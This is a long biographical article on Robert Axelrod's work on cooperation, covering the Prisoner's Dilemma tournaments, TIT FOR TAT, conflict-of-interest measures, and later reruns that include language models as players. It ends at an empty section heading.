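# Robert Axelrod: life and work of a political scientist who studied cooperation

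## Education, first books and the move to Michigan, 1943 to 1976

Robert Axelrod (born 1943) is an American political scientist who taught at the University of Michigan from 1974 until he retired in 2019. He studies how people, states and even cells that look after only themselves can come to cooperate. He is best known for the computer tournaments he ran around 1980, in which programs played a simple game of trust against one another. The citation for his National Medal of Science, quoted in Warren's *Robert Axelrod*, also mentions complexity theory, international security and the use of social science models in biology. He trained as a mathematician, and in much of his work he simplifies a political question until he can study it with mathematics or a computer, then checks the answer against real events.

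### School, college and summer jobs

Axelrod grew up in Chicago and then in Evanston, a suburb with excellent public schools. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) recalls that in the autumn of 1959 a school friend, Steve Crocker, later a pioneer of the internet, suggested they teach themselves to program. Nearby Northwestern University had a single computer, an IBM 650, which filled much of a large room with its equipment. Users signed up for it in fifteen-minute blocks. Axelrod got a summer job there. He would run a program from punched cards, watch it fail, punch a corrected card and try again before his time ran out. Among the computer centre's journals he found Arthur Samuel's article on a program that had learned checkers well enough to beat Samuel himself. The article led him to follow chess programs and, later, the tournaments between them.

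For a school science project, Axelrod wrote a simulation of hypothetical life forms, inspired by a pet baby alligator that scrounged for food in a washtub. His simulated animal searched its neighbourhood for food under a range of rules, and the best rule used clues in the environment about where food was likely to be. The animals never met one another, which is the main difference from the simulations he built as a professor. The project made him one of forty finalists in the 1961 Westinghouse Science Talent Search, a national contest for high school students.

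Each finalist had to write a few paragraphs on the most needed scientific discovery and on his or her own future. Axelrod, then seventeen, chose an understanding of how a person makes decisions, and thought that psychology, physiology and artificial intelligence were most likely to provide it. He expected the greatest advances of the next 25 years to come from "the uniting of two previously independent studies, such as mathematics and biology". Society for Science's *Robert Axelrod*, the contest organiser's page on him, confirms the project and the remarks on decisions. Axelrod now reads the statement as a forecast of his career. That is partly fair, since he later worked with an evolutionary biologist and borrowed methods from artificial intelligence. But he also wrote in 1961 that he might not go into science, and that if he did, it would probably be as a mathematician.

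He took a BA in mathematics at the University of Chicago in 1964, after three years. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union approached nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, came in his second year. Axelrod could not see why Washington had run such a risk over missiles that Moscow could as easily have launched from somewhere else. Warren traces Axelrod's search for a mathematical theory of brinkmanship to this puzzle. In *Biography of Robert Axelrod* (2007), Elinor Ostrom, a fellow political scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, likewise named his "fascination and distress about threats to peace" as a major source of his energy. The crisis seems to explain his turn to political science better than his decision to leave mathematics, for which the memoir gives other reasons. By his third year he doubted that he was good enough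 for a distinguished career in pure mathematics, he did not want a career that peaked in his thirties, and the questions on the doctoral qualifying exam put him off.

His summers introduced him to other fields and to the people who planned for nuclear war. In 1962 he worked at Chicago's Committee on Mathematical Biology, where he read Darwin and learned to think about whole populations instead of individuals. Axelrod (2025) gives the dates of the jobs that followed in *Curriculum Vitae*. He spent the summers of 1963 and 1964 at the Hudson Institute, the think tank of the nuclear-war theorist Herman Kahn. When Axelrod, a liberal dove, proposed to study de-escalation, Kahn, a conservative hawk, told him to spend the summer on it. In 1965 he was an intern in the Pentagon office that kept the records of the missile crisis. There he read two cables from Moscow, the first anguished and the second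 hard. Kennedy had answered the first and ignored the second, and Axelrod came to see the first as a possible attempt by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to elicit cooperation. After a summer at the Bureau of the Budget, he went in 1967 to RAND, a think tank that worked for the Pentagon, and interviewed officials about what they had learned from that year's Six-Day War. He found that the lessons were very narrow and that an agency's position depended partly on its leader's personal preferences.

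### Game theory and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Axelrod learned the basics on his own in college from *Games and Decisions* (1957), a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, and took the subject up again in graduate school at Yale. The textbook introduced him to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither knowing what the other will do. These are the payoffs Axelrod used, with the first player's payoff before the second's:

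| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the first player a higher payoff in both cases, so the first player does not need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. The second player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the puzzle is commonly thought to illustrate a conflict between individual and group rationality. Axelrod's own example is an arms race, in which each side races ahead for fear of falling behind, though both would have been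 better off slowing down.

Luce and Raiffa explained why the prospect of retaliation doesn't sustain cooperation in a repeated game when both players know how long it will last. Suppose the game lasts 200 moves. On move 200 there is no later move to consider, so both players defect, as they would in a single game. Both can work this out in advance, so nothing they do on move 199 can change what happens on move 200, and they defect on move 199 as well. The same reasoning applies to move 198, and so on back to the first. Two players who follow this reasoning, called backward induction, earn 200 points each, while steady cooperation would have earned them 600 each. The argument requires a last move that both players can foresee, and each must be confident that the other will reason this way to the end.

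Axelrod thought the logic was impeccable but doubted that it described real people. He would not expect an opponent to reason back through 200 moves, and he supposed the opponent would not expect it of him, even if both understood the game perfectly. He would at least try cooperating at the start to see whether it worked. The question behind his computer tournaments became how to play against someone who may also be looking for a way out of endless mutual defection.

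### Measuring conflict of interest

Luce and Raiffa also gave Axelrod the subject of his doctorate by leaving a term undefined. They refer in their first sentence to mankind's preoccupation with "conflict of interest" but never say what it means. Axelrod thought of it as a matter of degree. Partners who gain and lose together have none, and players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, have the most. He wanted a way to measure the cases in between.

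Axelrod followed the example of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had listed the properties that a measure of information should have and then proved that only one measure has them all. Axelrod set out to do the same for conflict of interest in a bargaining game devised by the mathematician John Nash. In Nash's game, two players each make a demand. If both demands can be met, both players get what they asked for; otherwise the status quo continues. Axelrod wanted his measure to depend on how much each player could gain over the status quo, but not on the units used to count the gain. He struggled with the problem on and off for two years, then woke up with the answer one morning in the summer before his second year at Yale. He published it in 1967, received his PhD in 1969 and made the measure the basis of his first book, *Conflict of Interest* (1970).

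Conflict of interest, on this definition, is the share of all possible pairs of demands that the two players cannot have together. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, quotes the book's wording, "the proportion of the joint demand area which is infeasible", and sets out the geometry. Let *x* be the first player's demand and *y* the second's. Scale each so that 0 is what the player has without an agreement and 1 is the most the player could get from any feasible agreement. The pairs of demands then fill a square with an area of 1. If *F* is the feasible part of the square, the conflict of interest *c* is

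*c* = 1 − area(*F*).

If two people must divide a fixed sum of money and each wants as much of it as possible, their demands *x* and *y* can both be met only if *x* + *y* is at most 1. The feasible pairs form the triangle below the diagonal, which has an area of 1/2, so *c* = 1/2. If they are instead dividing an apple and an orange, and one cares only about the apple and the other only about the orange, each can get everything he or she wants. The whole square is feasible, so *c* = 0.

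Most bargains fall somewhere in between. Suppose the two people dividing the money value each extra dollar less than the one before, so that a share *s* of the sum is worth √*s* to whoever gets it. An even split then gives each person about 71 percent of the satisfaction of getting the whole sum. The edge of the feasible area curves outward into a quarter circle, *x*² + *y*² = 1, and *c* falls to 1 − π/4, or about 0.21, which means that their interests conflict less even though the sum is the same.

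A direct conflict over money scores only 1/2 because bargainers can usually draw lots for who gets everything, with any odds they like. This makes every average result in the triangle below the diagonal possible. *c* rises above 1/2 only where they cannot draw lots.

Axelrod also wanted to connect the measure to behaviour. He proposed that, other things being equal, more conflict of interest makes "conflictful behavior" more probable. Hausken objects that Axelrod never defined such behaviour in general, and that the measure leaves strategy out. His example is a game with two stable outcomes, one that pays the players 4 and 3 and another that pays them 3 and 4. If both hold out for their favourite, they get 1 and 2. Without lotteries, and with these payoffs as the best each can hope for, Axelrod's measure comes to 1/6. If holding out instead leaves both with 0, the range of possible gains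 grows while the infeasible corner stays the same size, and *c* drops to 1/16. That makes sense if the question is how much the two have in common, because both now have more to lose from failing to agree. But Hausken expects them to behave with more conflict, because when a breakdown hurts more, each player has better reason to think that the other will give way, and so insists harder.

Hausken seems to be more accurate than Axelrod about behaviour, and the missile crisis is an example. A breakdown could have meant nuclear war, so by Axelrod's measure the conflict of interest should have been small, yet the two governments came close to war. The measure still describes how incompatible two parties' wants are, but predicting when they will fight also requires a theory of threats.

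### Italian coalitions

Axelrod also needed a case from real politics for his dissertation, and he chose the formation of governing coalitions in Italy. From 1953 to 1969 the country had seventeen coalitions and eight parties, which could be roughly ordered from left to right. He knew only the order of the parties, not the distances between them, so he could not calculate *c* directly and used a simpler rule. A coalition should have a majority, its members should be next to one another in the left-right order, and it should include no party it could drop while still meeting those two conditions. He called this a minimal connected winning coalition.

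Suppose five parties, from left to right, hold 25, 10, 30, 15 and 20 of 100 seats. The first and third together have 55, enough to govern. Under Axelrod's rule, they would also include the second party, because it strengthens the coalition and, since it lies between them, adds no new disagreement. Older theories, which treated politics as a zero-sum contest for office, gave no reason to expect the extra partner.

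*Evaluating Conflict of Interest Theory* (1984), a later test on Western European cabinets, reproduces the figures from Axelrod's book. Ten of the seventeen Italian coalitions fitted the rule. To find out how many would have fitted by chance, Axelrod counted 128 majority combinations of eight parties. On average, 2.6 of these, or about 2 per cent, fitted the rule at any one time. Chance alone would therefore have produced 0.34 fits in seventeen, and the actual number was 29 times as high.

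The 1984 paper criticizes this calculation for assuming that all parties have equal weight. The criticism seems mistaken about the number of majorities. If eight parties are divided into two camps, one camp has a majority unless they tie, so without ties half of the 256 combinations are majorities, whatever the parties' sizes. A better objection is that the calculation treats every majority as equally likely, including a cabinet of Communists and neo-fascists, so almost any theory that distinguishes left from right would outperform it. The comparison with rival theories is more informative. Axelrod reports that his predictions were more accurate than those of four other published theories, all of which ignored ideology.

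He also claimed that coalitions with no unnecessary conflict of interest last longer. In Italy, those that fitted his rule survived 14 months on average and the others 8. The memoir counts this as additional support and describes the misfits as "few", though they made up seven of the seventeen coalitions. The finding did not hold up elsewhere, as *Evaluating Conflict of Interest Theory* found no statistically significant link in any single country between a cabinet's fit with the rule and how long it lasted. But by 1984 most later coalition theorists had kept the broader idea that parties look for partners who want similar things.

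### Maps of belief

In his work on coalitions, Axelrod assumed that politicians know what they want. He next studied how they think they will get it. *Structure of decision* (Axelrod, 1976), which he edited and partly wrote, sets out a method for drawing a "cognitive map", a diagram of the causal beliefs that a decision maker states about a particular problem. A coder breaks a text into assertions, each with a cause, an effect and a sign. A plus sign means that more of the cause brings more of the effect, and a minus sign means that it brings less. Each concept becomes a point on the map, and each assertion becomes an arrow.

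One can then check whether a speaker's advice follows from the speaker's beliefs by multiplying the signs along each path from a policy to what the speaker values. For example, a minister might say that withdrawing troops will weaken a friendly government, and that a strong friendly government is good for Britain. Minus times plus is minus, so withdrawal is a bad policy on these beliefs, and the minister would be inconsistent to recommend it. The test gives no clear answer if some paths are positive and others negative, and it can't be used to choose between two policies that both come out positive.

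For this Axelrod needed verbatim records of leaders arguing over a decision. He found them in the papers of the British Eastern Committee, a cabinet-level body that met in 1918, and later in Japan, where a professor tracked down suitable documents for him. A 1977 article compared the British and Japanese cases with the Munich crisis of 1938. Axelrod was surprised that the arguments in the British and Japanese records contained almost no feedback loops. A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point, as when inflation pushes up wages and higher wages push up inflation. An arms race is another example. A minister who overlooks the loop can see that the enemy's weapons are a threat, but will miss that building weapons in response may lead the enemy to build more.

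Axelrod could not tell whether the speakers failed to notice the loops or left them out to keep their arguments simple, since a map made from speeches can only contain what someone chose to say aloud. The book reported satisfactory agreement between coders, but Axelrod later wrote that people find it hard to identify causal statements reliably, and that this had limited the project. Other researchers still took up the approach. Causal Map's *fifty years* (2025) calls the book a seminal contribution to causal mapping, which people have since used in fields from management science to ecology.

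### Berkeley and the move to Michigan

Axelrod began his work on cognitive maps at the University of California, Berkeley, where he taught from 1968 to 1974, with a year's leave at the London School of Economics. The campus was in turmoil over the Vietnam War, which he actively opposed, and other issues. His department was deeply divided, but it recommended him for tenure early. Its college turned him down without giving a reason and told the department never to recommend him again.

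He has since wondered whether he had made an enemy of a senior professor or should have stuck to one area of research. He also heard second-hand that the college's executive committee had seen his use of mathematics as a threat to its left-wing values, an idea he calls absurd. These explanations are guesses, and all of them come from Axelrod. His list of publications does show that he worked in several areas. By the end of 1973 he had written on public opinion, military aid, electoral coalitions, the psychology of perception and conflict of interest.

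Michigan then offered him a tenured joint appointment in political science and a new institute of public policy. Once he had that offer, Berkeley relented. He thought about it overnight and chose Michigan, where departments encouraged their faculty to collaborate across disciplines. Axelrod considers his six years at Berkeley his least creative, because he was trying to please others by building a good case for tenure. During those years he produced his first book and two articles in the *American Political Science Review*, the discipline's leading journal. But the book's central idea dated from graduate school, and he did not run his first tournament until he had held tenure for several years.

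## The computer tournaments and The Evolution of Cooperation

At Michigan, Axelrod went back to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists had proposed several strategies for it, which are complete rules for choosing a move after any history of moves. Some relied on deterrence, some on reciprocity and others on statistical learning about the opponent. It was not clear from the literature which was best.

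Axelrod got little help from laboratory experiments. He thought that watching college students who were new to the game was like studying chess by watching beginners. The students also played by trial and error, sometimes out of boredom, so it was hard to tell why anyone succeeded. He then had an expert play against a program whose strategy only Axelrod knew. In his memoir, Axelrod identifies the expert as James March, a prominent social scientist who already knew the game, and says that after a few moves March was delighted to be ahead of the computer and did not notice that both were doing badly. In an earlier article, from 2012, Axelrod had named the player as the sociologist James Coleman, so he probably misremembered in at least one of the accounts. Axelrod concluded that both sides would have to play strategies written in advance.

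Axelrod's interest in game-playing programs, which began with Samuel's checkers player, led him to a way to compare such strategies. Chess programs had competed in tournaments since 1970, and in the late 1970s he decided to hold one for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The two rounds

For the first round, Axelrod invited professional game theorists to submit programs and received fourteen, from the fields of political science, economics, psychology, sociology and mathematics. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (Tesfatsion, 2003) records that each game lasted 200 moves and that Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. The program with the highest average score won.

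That program was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport, a peace researcher at the University of Toronto, submitted it. It averaged 504 points a game, and the runner-up averaged 500. Steady cooperation by both players would have earned each 600. Axelrod had expected a complicated program to win, as in computer chess, but TIT FOR TAT was the simplest entry. He published the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a "primer" on playing the game well (Axelrod, 1980).

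A strategy's success depends on which other strategies it meets, so Axelrod held a second round. He advertised in magazines for computer hobbyists and sent entrants the first round's results and his analysis. The 62 entrants ranged from a ten-year-old to professors of computer science and evolutionary biology. With RANDOM included, 63 strategies competed.

This time the players did not know when a game would end, so they could not use backward induction from a known last move. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the announced rule that each move had a 0.00346 chance of ending the game, which gives a median length of 200 moves. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths beforehand and used them for every pair. He printed only four (63, 77, 151 and 308) but gave the average as 151, so Knight and colleagues infer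 that the fifth was 156.

Rapoport entered TIT FOR TAT again, and it won again, although everyone knew it was the strategy to beat. Axelrod calls this "the most exciting moment in my career".

### Winning without beating anyone

TIT FOR TAT cannot outscore its opponent in a game. It cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it defects as often as the opponent, or one time fewer if the opponent defects on the last move. Each extra defection puts a player 5 points ahead, so TIT FOR TAT either ties or loses by 5 points.

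If TIT FOR TAT plays 200 moves against a program that always defects, it loses the first move and then both defect, so it scores 199 points and the defector 204. But each program also plays a copy of itself. Two copies of TIT FOR TAT earn 600 points each and two defectors earn 200 each, so the totals are 799 for TIT FOR TAT and 404 for the defector. If Axelrod had counted victories over individual opponents instead of points, TIT FOR TAT would have come last in the first round, with none. Points are the better measure for his purpose, because a country in an arms race gains little by being slightly ahead in a ruinous contest.

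Axelrod analyzed the three million choices made in the second round to find what successful strategies had in common. The best predictor of success was being "nice", his word for never being the first to defect. It also helped to be forgiving, which means returning to cooperation once the other player does. He was surprised that a strategy should also be provokable, responding promptly to even a single defection, because he had expected some patience to work better.

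The results of a strategy called Grim Trigger show that forgiveness mattered a good deal. Grim Trigger cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. It is nice and provokable, and its threat is as severe as possible. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, reports that it came 7th of the 14 entries in the first round and 52nd of 62 in the second, where it was the worst of the 39 nice ones. Many opponents defected occasionally to test whether they could do so unpunished. The threat became apparent only after a defection had triggered it, and both sides then did badly for the rest of the game.

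The finding about niceness also needs qualifying, because 39 of the second-round entries were nice. Nice strategies never defect against one another, so each nice entry was assured of full cooperation in most of its games. To check that TIT FOR TAT had not merely benefited from weak opponents, Axelrod simulated a population in which unsuccessful strategies gradually died out. TIT FOR TAT still did better than any other submission.

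### When reciprocity can last, and how it can start

Axelrod also wanted results that did not depend on who had entered the tournaments. He used a number *w*, between 0 and 1, for the weight of the next move's payoff relative to the present one. For example, *w* is 0.9 if a game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each move. He called the influence of later moves on present choices the "shadow of the future".

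Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), *R* the reward for mutual cooperation (3), *P* the payoff for mutual defection (1) and *S* the payoff for cooperating against a defector (0). Suppose everyone else plays TIT FOR TAT. A player who always cooperates with them earns *R* on every move, worth *R*/(1 − *w*) in total. Since TIT FOR TAT reacts only to the last move, there are just two alternatives to consider:

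- Always defecting earns *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*).
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns *T* and *S* in turn, worth (*T* + *wS*)/(1 − *w*²).

Cooperating is at least as good as both if

*w* ≥ the larger of (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

With the tournament payoffs, these fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so *w* must be at least 2/3. At exactly 2/3, cooperating and alternating each earn 9 points, and always defecting earns 7.

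Under this condition, no other strategy can do better against TIT FOR TAT than TIT FOR TAT itself. This stability is limited because players who always cooperate do equally well among TIT FOR TAT players. They could become common by chance, and a defector could then exploit them. Universal defection is also stable, whatever the value of *w*, because a lone cooperator among defectors can only lose by cooperating.

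How, then, could cooperation begin? Take *w* = 0.9 and a population of defectors, who earn 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points from each other. A newcomer playing TIT FOR TAT loses the first move and earns 9, so it cannot spread alone. Two such newcomers earn 30 from a game with each other. If a share *p* of their games are with each other, they do better than the defectors when

30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10,

which means that *p* must be more than 1/21, or just under 5 percent. The calculation assumes that the newcomers are too few to affect what the defectors earn. It also requires them to meet one another more often than a tiny minority would by chance, as neighbours or relatives do.

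A small cluster of defectors cannot invade a population of TIT FOR TAT players. A defector earns 14 from a TIT FOR TAT player and 10 from another defector, while TIT FOR TAT players earn 30 from each other, so the defectors do worse however tightly they cluster.

### Hamilton and the *Science* paper

Axelrod thought these results might matter to biology but knew he lacked expertise in the field. He asked the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who had entered the tournament, to collaborate. Dawkins suggested William Hamilton, who turned out to be at Michigan too. Hamilton later wrote that he had "long yearned for and dreaded" meeting a game theorist. After a phone call and a lunch, he proposed a joint paper. Axelrod would supply the main ideas and the tournaments, and Hamilton would supply the biological examples and "a natural scientist's style".

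Biologists already had two explanations of why animals help one another, which Hochberg describes in *Complexity in the Evolution of Cooperation*. Hamilton had shown in 1964 how natural selection can favour helping relatives, who share many of the helper's genes. In 1971 Robert Trivers had argued that unrelated animals could gain by returning favours. Axelrod and Hamilton's paper, published in *Science* in March 1981, gave Trivers's idea a firmer mathematical basis. They asked whether a strategy does well among varied opponents, resists invasion once established and can get started at all, according to the Ford School's *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation* (2019). Kinship helped with getting started, since relatives could form the first cluster of cooperators. The players did not need to reason, because selection could favour reciprocity even in bacteria if those that reciprocated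 left more descendants.

Axelrod concedes that later research did not support all of Hamilton's proposed examples. His favourite test is Manfred Milinski's experiment with sticklebacks, small fish that approach a predatory pike to inspect it, often in pairs. Milinski gave a single fish a dummy pike and a mirror to simulate a companion. The fish usually went closer to the pike when the mirror was angled so that the reflection seemed to keep level with it than when the reflection seemed to hang back. Reciprocity would explain this, but so would a preference for company near a predator.

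### The book and the trenches

Axelrod hates writing and hesitated to take time from research for a popular book. A book he had found through a review in a sociology journal encouraged him. It drew on the diaries and memoirs of British and German soldiers in the trenches of the First World War, who practised what they called "live and let live". Between major battles, each side largely held back from harming the other as long as the other did the same. The same units faced each other for long periods, so each could reward restraint and punish attacks.

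Axelrod meant the trenches only as an illustration, since he had picked one event from a huge number of possible ones, but many readers took them as compelling evidence that the theory applied to the real world. He was right to be cautious, because the case shows that reciprocity can arise between enemies without a central authority, but not how often it does.

In 1982 Axelrod sent a draft to Douglas Hofstadter, a columnist for *Scientific American*, whom he did not know. Hofstadter wrote about it in May 1983 and introduced Axelrod to his own publisher, Martin Kessler of Basic Books. Kessler warned that every equation halves the number of readers and suggested putting technical material in appendices. *The Evolution of Cooperation* came out in 1984 and has since appeared in twelve languages. By 2000 other authors were citing it more than 300 times a year. In *Citation Classic Commentary*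 (Axelrod, 1992) he attributed its success partly to a widespread wish for a "hardheaded" case for cooperation. Basic Books issued a revised edition of the book (Axelrod, 2025) in May 2025.

Hofstadter thought the approach left something out. A shop clerk had once run after him to return a $20 bill he had left on the counter, and he doubted that self-interest could explain this. Axelrod agreed that altruism matters in human life, but he was asking whether cooperation could emerge without it.

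### Noise and other criticisms

The objection Axelrod considers most important concerns noise, meaning occasional errors in carrying out a move or in perceiving the other player's. The tournaments had none. Suppose two TIT FOR TAT players are cooperating (C) and the first defects (D) by mistake on move 3:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | C | C | D (error) | C | D | C |
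| **Second player** | C | C | C | D | C | D |
| **Payoffs** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

The second player retaliates on move 4, the first retaliates for that on move 5, and they continue taking turns defecting until another error, which may restore cooperation or lock both players into defection. Over a long enough game, the pair spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the errors are. The average payoff falls from 3 to (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

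Axelrod credits Per Molander with first pointing out, in 1985, that a little generosity solves the problem. A generous version of TIT FOR TAT leaves some defections unpunished, which breaks the echo. The generosity must have a limit. If the player forgives a share *g* of defections, an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns an average of (5 + 3*g*)/2 points per move in a long game. This is more than the 3 points per move from steady cooperation when *g* is above 1/3.

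In 1995 Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu reran the second round with noise and some added strategies. Two versions of TIT FOR TAT did well: one that forgave 10 percent of defections, and a "contrite" one that accepts retaliation for its own mistaken defection without hitting back. Unlike forgiveness, contrition works only if the player knows that it made the mistake, so it does not help when the other side has misread a cooperative move.

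Axelrod had seen excessive forgiveness in person at a US–Soviet conference in 1988. He asked a specialist from each country to play, and warned them that each move had a one-in-six chance of going wrong. The American, Catherine Kelleher, cooperated only three times in nine moves. Her opponent, Sergei Blagovolin, cooperated five times and attributed most of her defections to error. She had defected deliberately because she expected him to make that assumption.

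The economist Ken Binmore has raised a different objection, based on the folk theorem, which game theorists knew long before the tournaments. According to the theorem, if the future matters enough, players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves by defecting. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other defects on every second move. They average 1.5 and 4 points per move. Both do better than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain even this unequal arrangement. Mutual cooperation is therefore only one of many possible outcomes, and TIT FOR TAT is only one way to reach it. Axelrod replies that the theorem does not show which strategy to use or which outcome to expect, and that his tests help with both questions. His reply is fair, but a tournament can answer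 those questions only for the opponents it includes.

The third challenge came in 1993, when Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported in *Nature* that a strategy called win-stay lose-shift outperformed TIT FOR TAT. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. Two players using it recover quickly from an error. The player who defects by mistake gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and return to cooperation. But against a constant defector, the strategy cooperates on every other move and averages only half a point a move.

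Axelrod and Wu had included win-stay lose-shift in their noisy rerun of the tournament. It did poorly, and it died out when they let successful strategies multiply. Axelrod also objects that Nowak and Sigmund valued distant payoffs as highly as immediate ones. Nowak and Sigmund's result still holds for the population they simulated, but these points suggest that the strategy is risky where some opponents never cooperate.

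### Later reruns

The code for the first round is lost, but the Fortran code for the second round's entries survives. Knight and colleagues got it running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with the original game lengths. TIT FOR TAT won about 63 percent of the time. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which ranked third in the original tournament, won another 31 percent. It behaves much like TIT FOR TAT but can break out of a cycle of alternating defections, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile. TIT FOR TAT was therefore the most likely winner, though Axelrod could have had a different one by chance.

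The mix of entrants also helped TIT FOR TAT. Many had read about its first victory and wrote programs that cooperated well with it, and the average cooperation rate was 75 percent. When Knight and colleagues added noise by flipping 1 percent of moves, Borufsen's entry came 10th, ahead of TIT FOR TAT. They acknowledge that this test is hard on entrants who had no reason to prepare for noise. They then combined the old entries with 209 newer strategies, without noise. Computer-trained strategies took most of the top places, and the best original entry, again Borufsen's, came 16th. Axelrod writes that his critics left "the basic arguments intact". That is true of the argument for reciprocity, since the top strategies still cooperated strongly with one another, but not of the claim that TIT FOR TAT is the best way to practise it.

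Researchers have also entered language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in such tournaments. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) set models from OpenAI and Google against ten older strategies, including TIT FOR TAT. Each of the twelve players began with two copies, and over five phases the higher scorers gained copies while the others lost them. Before every move, the models received the payoffs, the history of the game and the chance that it would end after that round. This chance was 10, 25 or 75 percent, so *w* was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Axelrod's threshold of 2/3 lies between 0.75 and 0.25.

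With the newer pair of models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the population did not change at 0.75. At 0.25, cooperation collapsed. Gemini cooperated on 2.2 percent of its moves and ended with 16 of the 24 places, and a version of TIT FOR TAT that opens by defecting took the other 8. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 95.7 percent of its moves and had died out by the third phase. At 0.9, both models mostly cooperated, but the winner was a program that guesses its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply. TIT FOR TAT kept its two places.

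These results fit Axelrod's condition but do not test it closely, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each case once and tried no value between 0.25 and 0.75. The results also do not establish lasting differences between the companies. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that over successive versions, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's Flash models.

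In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) kept closer to Axelrod's format by having four newer models write complete strategies. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles, and the strategies played games of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of twelve players in which successful types replaced unsuccessful ones. With equal numbers at the start and no noise, the cooperative type won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, the aggressive type took over in 12 to 65 percent of runs, depending on the combination, compared with the 67 percent expected from its starting share alone. When one move in ten was flipped at random, the range rose to 52 to 77 percent.

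## The BACH group and computer models of society

Axelrod developed most of his post-tournament models in a small discussion group at Michigan called BACH, after its founders Burks, Axelrod, Cohen and Holland. Arthur Burks was a philosopher and mathematician who had worked with John von Neumann on some of the earliest computers. Michael Cohen was a political scientist who studied organizations, and John Holland was a computer scientist and a former student of Burks. They shared an interest in complex adaptive systems, such as markets, cities and immune systems, which consist of many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to experience.

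Accounts differ on when the group began. Axelrod dates the first meetings to 1975 or 1976, but the *History* web page of the university's Center for the Study of Complex Systems puts them in the 1980s. In the preface to *The Complexity of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1997), he wrote that he had belonged to the group for "well over a decade". He would be unlikely to describe more than twenty years that way, so the later date may be closer. However, he recalls that William Hamilton, his co-author on the 1981 *Science* paper, joined in about 1979.

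Holland convened the group, which met for two hours almost every other week for more than 25 years. Usually one member presented an unfinished idea or a problem, and because they took turns, each could get help every couple of months. Axelrod valued the meetings because he could risk looking foolish there. Most unusual ideas are bad, so anyone who hopes to find a good one has to try out many, and in most settings that hurts a scholar's reputation somewhat. The other members already knew his work well, so one silly suggestion did little harm.

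The computer scientist Rick Riolo was a member from the start, and the mathematician and economist Carl Simon joined in about 1982. Douglas Hofstadter, who came to Michigan in 1984 and stayed for four years, brought his student Melanie Mitchell into the group. Later members included the microbiologist Michael Savageau, the political scientist Scott Page, the physicist Mark Newman, and the ecologist Mercedes Pascual.

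Michigan's Center for the Study of Complex Systems grew out of this circle and an informal university programme. The university established it in 1999 with Simon as its first director. The centre's own history lists the BACH members, including Axelrod, as founding members, but lists no office that he held. He seems to have contributed more to the research behind the centre than to running it.

### Agents instead of equations

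A standard economic model assumes that people know their options and choose the best one. The modeller then solves equations to find an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing their choice. Axelrod thought scholars favoured this approach more because it let them prove things than because it was realistic. When many actors learn by trial and error or copy one another, the equations usually become too hard to solve.

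In an agent-based model, the researcher instead gives each actor a few simple rules, simulates their interactions on a computer and observes the overall result. In a tribute to Holland, Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe how he and his colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research, modelled a stock market this way. Economic theory at the time assumed that traders were fully rational, which made bubbles and crashes hard to explain. Holland's group simulated traders who gradually learned to forecast prices, and the simulated market reproduced several puzzling features of real markets.

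Axelrod called simulation a third way of doing science. The modeller starts from explicit assumptions, as a mathematician does, but then studies the model's output as data. He wanted the assumptions to be as simple as possible, so that a surprising result could be traced to its cause. Such a model can show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not that they produced it in the real world. Axelrod claimed only that it would "aid intuition".

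### Evolving a strategy

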